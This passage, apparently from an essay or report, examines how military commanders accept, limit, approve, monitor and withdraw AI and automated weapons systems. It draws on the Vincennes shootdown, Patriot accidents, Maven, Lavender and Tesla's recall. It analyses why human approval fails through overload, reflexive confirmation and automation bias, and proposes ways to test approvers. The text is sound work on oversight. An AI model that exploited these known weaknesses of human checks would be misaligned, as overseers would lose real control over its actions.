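Cadets also aren't commanders, and the two groups may trust AI differently. Earlier surveys by Lushenko and Sparrow found that some military respondents trusted AI in theory but had conservative views on how to use and oversee it. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which younger people trusted AI more than older people did. If trust falls with age, senior officers may trust a machine less than the operators they command. If the difference is instead generational, it will disappear as today's cadets are promoted.

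### Accepting a system and setting its limits

A commander first decides whether to accept the system. Test results for the machine alone aren't enough, because her operators will be working with it. A slightly less accurate machine can make a better team if operators find its errors easier to catch, and she can learn this only by testing the candidate machines with ordinary crews.

A unit commander rarely chooses what her service buys, so somebody has to ask these questions earlier. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes certifying autonomous weapons before the government awards a contract. This would give the military and Congress the same evidence on where a system works and when it is most likely to fail. The certificate would help a commander if it included figures for her conditions, but she would learn little more from a bare pass than the cadets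 learned from the phrase "extensive testing".

Next, the commander decides where and when the machine may act. She does this partly to keep it inside its operating envelope, but her orders can also create a contextual assumption. Before the Vincennes accident, US directives in the Gulf required ships to label every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, which was both a civilian and a military airport. Crowe thought that even if nobody had mistaken the airliner for an F-14, it would have kept a label of this kind and the crew would probably have acted the same way. Crist ordered the directives corrected afterwards.

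A default like this has the same effect as the starting probability in a machine's software, and it applies to every ship at once. A commander should therefore review such defaults whenever the traffic changes, as she would the drone's path map. She can also limit the damage from a shared flaw by installing new software at two posts before the other eight, or by covering the most important valley with a different kind of sensor.

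### Choosing what needs human approval

Human approval, which many people see as the main safeguard on military AI, works only if the approver can find out enough in the time available. An approver who receives 600 recommended targets in a ten-hour shift has one minute for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, he can check only 60. If 5% of the targets are wrong and he chooses the 60 at random and approves the rest, he will catch about three of the 30 errors.

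If the commander sees only the machine's own summary, he may not catch even those errors. Refusing a few recommendations to show that he was exercising judgement wouldn't help, because without other information he would mostly be refusing correct ones.

In the Vincennes incident, a second approver did not change the outcome. When an aircraft was 28 miles away, the ship's crew told headquarters that it was an approaching Iranian F-14 and that they intended to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. The task force commander agreed, on condition that the crew warn the aircraft first. The inquiry judged his decision correct given what he knew. But everything he knew about the aircraft came from the ship, so he had no grounds to question the identification.

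Repetition can also turn approval into a reflex. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a medical machine that often stopped with error messages nobody could understand. Operators had to press P to proceed, sometimes dozens or hundreds of times a day. When a real fault occurred, one operator pressed P several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. High accuracy can add to the problem. A review cited in the West Point study found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

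In some Patriot missile accidents, a person had to confirm the shot and did so. Breaking Defense reports that Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied Patriot for decades, concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

AI-assisted targeting makes the problem more urgent, though the public evidence varies in quality. Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data to help find targets. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 support staff. For the 2026 war against Iran, they rely on press reports that Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a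 short time.

Early reports alleged that operators using Lavender, an Israeli system, in Gaza had only seconds to decide on the targets it suggested. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the important decision was the commanders' earlier choice of that level. An operator can spend an hour on each target and still approve many wrong ones if the commander has set the confidence threshold too low.

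Speed and staff numbers don't measure how many targets were wrong or how often an approver refused one. If 20 people really do the work of 2,000, each is responsible for a hundred times as much output. Whether they can still question that output depends on how much of the old staff's work was checking and how much was copying data between systems.

A commander can test whether an approver catches the machine's errors by planting some in an exercise. If she plants 20 and the approver accepts them all, she can be 95% confident that he catches fewer than about 14% of errors like these. His rate in real operations may be lower still, because people are often more alert in an exercise than in the third week of a campaign. She could then give him fewer cases to approve, or a source the machine doesn't use, such as a list of civilian flights or a patrol he can call. If neither is possible, his approval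 still identifies someone to hold responsible, but she shouldn't count it as a check on the machine.

### Reporting upward and withdrawing a system

The commander also decides what her subordinates must report. After the Vincennes fired, its crew reported shooting down an F-14. More than nine hours later, their written report still put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending, while the recordings on board showed it at 13,500 feet and climbing. Headquarters could have found the contradiction sooner if the crew had sent the recorded track along with their summary.

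Reports of small errors are just as useful. If each of ten posts has one false alarm a month, each operator may dismiss it as bad luck. A commander who sees the pictures from all ten could notice that every false alarm involved a truck with a tarpaulin. The posts should send her their operators' records of disagreements with the machine, even when nothing went wrong. She also has to make these reports safe to send. Operators who expect trouble for overruling the machine will report fewer disagreements, and the commander may wrongly conclude that the machine is reliable.

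Her last decision is when to withdraw the machine. If the cause is a shared flaw, grounding only the drone that made the mistake leaves nine others that could make it too. But if the drones fail only on tarpaulins, she may not need to ground any of them. She can stop using them to identify covered trucks and keep them for everything else. It helps to choose the threshold beforehand, for example two confirmed errors of the same kind at different posts, because after months of good results she may be tempted to dismiss the second error.

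Tesla's driver assistance system shows how hard it is to fix a machine that people misuse. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that the US road safety agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. The agency concluded that the system didn't do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts. The update reached the whole fleet without garage visits, but it came with no training, and drivers could easily ignore the instructions. Four months later, the agency opened another investigation to determine whether the fix had worked.

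After the Vincennes accident, the US Navy kept Aegis in the Gulf. Crowe argued that it was the best available defence against Iran's anti-ship missiles, and that its radar had worked as designed. He recommended changing the displays so that a captain could see whether an aircraft was climbing or descending without looking away from the main screen. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon also planned psychological testing for Aegis operators, and that no officer or sailor would be disciplined.
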